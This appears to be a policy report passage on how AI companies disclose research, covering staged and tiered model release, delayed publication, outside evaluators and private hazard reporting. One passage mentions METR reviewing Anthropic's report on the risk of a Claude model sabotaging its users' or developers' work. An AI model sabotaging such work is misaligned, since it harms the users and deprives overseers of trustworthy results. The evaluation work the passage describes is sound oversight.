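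Smaller companies often publish almost nothing. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team examined 317 AI start-ups that had each been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a research paper. OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the team's criteria.

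The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Still, companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told the newspaper that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher observed that nobody pays Google for those patents.

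### Who gains most from a publication?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They argue that this depends mainly on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it.

Publishing a flaw in software often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix and send it to users within weeks. A convincing imitation of a voice is much harder to defend against, because people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Criminals have used such an imitation to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

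People gain most from a publication when they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". New ideas help strong groups that were close to finding them, code helps weaker groups, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

This reasoning also applies well to competition. A leader that publishes a new idea helps its closest rivals, while one that releases weights mostly helps developers with too few chips. Bostrom worried about many developers competing closely at the front of the race, so by this reasoning a paper on a new training method may be more dangerous than a finished model's weights.

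The argument about defence carries over less well. A programmer can repair a flaw after reading about it, but a safety researcher who reads a published method can't restore the leader's lost lead. Shevlane and Dafoe briefly consider careless rather than malicious use of a technology, which is closer to Bostrom's concern. They note that the main remedy for carelessness is to fix the technology itself, and that its inventors could delay publication until they have done so. For example, a developer might publish a training method only with the precautions it needs. Careful rivals would benefit, but a rival in a hurry could copy the method and skip the precautions.

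Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This weakens Bostrom's point that early work would have spread anyway, since it spreads partly because every group uses that excuse. But a leading group gains little from following a rule that its rivals ignore, as Szilard found when Joliot-Curie published.

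### Delays, stages and tests

The main compromises differ in what they reveal and to whom:

| Practice | What rivals get | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | The method, some months later | The same, equally late |
| Staged release | Weaker versions first, then the full model | Time to study the weaker versions |
| Access through an interface | Answers they can train on | Answers, and sometimes limited retraining |
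| Release of weights by tested risk | Weights of models that pass the tests | The same weights, but not the riskiest models |
| Disclosure to governments or evaluators | Little beyond the published conclusions | Detailed access for a chosen few |
| Confidential hazard reports | Nothing, unless they leak | Details of the danger, if they are among the recipients |

A six-month delay like DeepMind's covers much of the time rivals have recently needed to catch up on their own. Publishing after the delay gives away less of a lead than publishing immediately, though it still helps developers who are further behind. Safety researchers, however, have to wait just as long. A company could exempt findings about dangers from the delay, but the reports about DeepMind suggest that unflattering findings were among the hardest to publish. No study has compared how fast rivals progressed with and without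 such an embargo.

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. While OpenAI still withheld the full model, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in software security often last only about a month.

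The comparison was not quite fair, because a software company can fix a flaw in a month, but society takes longer to adapt to machine-written text. Two students also couldn't train a copy of a leading model today, so a staged release might delay poorly funded developers for longer than it did in 2019. It would do less to delay a rival with plenty of chips.

Casper and colleagues describe ways of staging an open-weight release. The simplest is to let a small group test the model first. A developer can also put part of the model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own servers, so no user has a complete copy. This makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. Releasing the model in encrypted form is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. None of the sixteen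 developers' reports mentioned staged release, so there is little evidence of how well it works for modern models.

A company that provides access to its models through an interface can withdraw a faulty model or limit who uses a dangerous one, but rivals can still train their own models on the answers its models give.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that people can manage the dangers, and otherwise restrict access. The proposal mainly addresses misuse, such as help with making pathogens. A model could meet that standard and still narrow the gap between rivals, as R1 did. A developer concerned about the race would also have to consider how far the released model is behind its own best model and what competitors could learn from the release.

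Tiers also work poorly if each company sets its own. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides what everyone can download.

### Telling only governments and evaluators

Bostrom expected some developers to disclose their capabilities only to audiences they thought would respond constructively. He noted that people who trust experts might welcome this, while others would object that decisions about AI are too important to leave to companies and officials. He also suggested that rivals could agree on a neutral third party to monitor each one's progress and help them coordinate.

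In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for the arrangement. Both companies promised that evaluators could publish freely. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private they sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets.

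The companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, lists ideas under discussion, such as having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Such a ban would close off one way for methods to spread, but it would also make it harder to compare companies and tell whether they were all keeping to an agreement to slow down.

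Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details from reports but does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

METR's work for Anthropic shows that confidential access can still lead to public criticism. In March METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' or developers' work. METR saw the full text and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May METR (2026) examined another report, on the risks of AI that automates research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that the internal survey Anthropic relied on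 was too small and its questions were too coarse.

METR later revised that review after Anthropic privately shared more evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic provided details of the survey, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Competitors learned that the original argument was weak but did not see most of this evidence. Anthropic chose whether to invite METR, so the arrangement would not work for companies that would rather avoid criticism.

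Governments have more power to demand access. But staff at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI have been reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about the centre's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). A company that fears the government will take over its project has another reason to reveal little.

### Reporting a danger in private

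A laboratory that discovers a danger could tell only the people able to fix it. This option makes a large difference in Ding's model, where a public warning may lead a rival to speed up. One of Ding's examples assumes that a private report reaches fewer defenders and so removes two thirds as much accident risk as a public warning. The middle column uses the same figures for laboratories that can report only in private.

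| | Public warnings only | Private reports only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they find | 18% | 31% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they find | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | – | 8% |
| Fall in accident risk (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The rival seldom reacts to public warnings. If it reacted often, all the advanced laboratories that report would do so privately, and public warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, which are not worth chasing. When laboratories can report either publicly or privately, about a third of the advanced ones that report do so privately.

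Ding assumes that private reports never leak, but a report about widely used software may have to go to many companies. A rumour about the report could also provoke rivals, as a rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem did. Anthropic combined public and private disclosure by announcing Mythos Preview but giving details of unrepaired flaws only to those who could fix them.

### What the law makes companies disclose

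Few rules change what rivals learn about one another's methods. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, developers of both open and closed models should take safety measures before release, document their models and tell the businesses that use them about risks. According to Özcan and colleagues, who reviewed the rules in July 2025, China's 2023 measures on generative AI also cover both kinds of model. But the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

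The United States has relied on disclosure to the government. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of advanced AI to report to the government, but President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. In June 2026 a new order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. The White House has kept the framework secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Publishing it would not reveal any company's methods, and would let each developer see what the government expects of its rivals.
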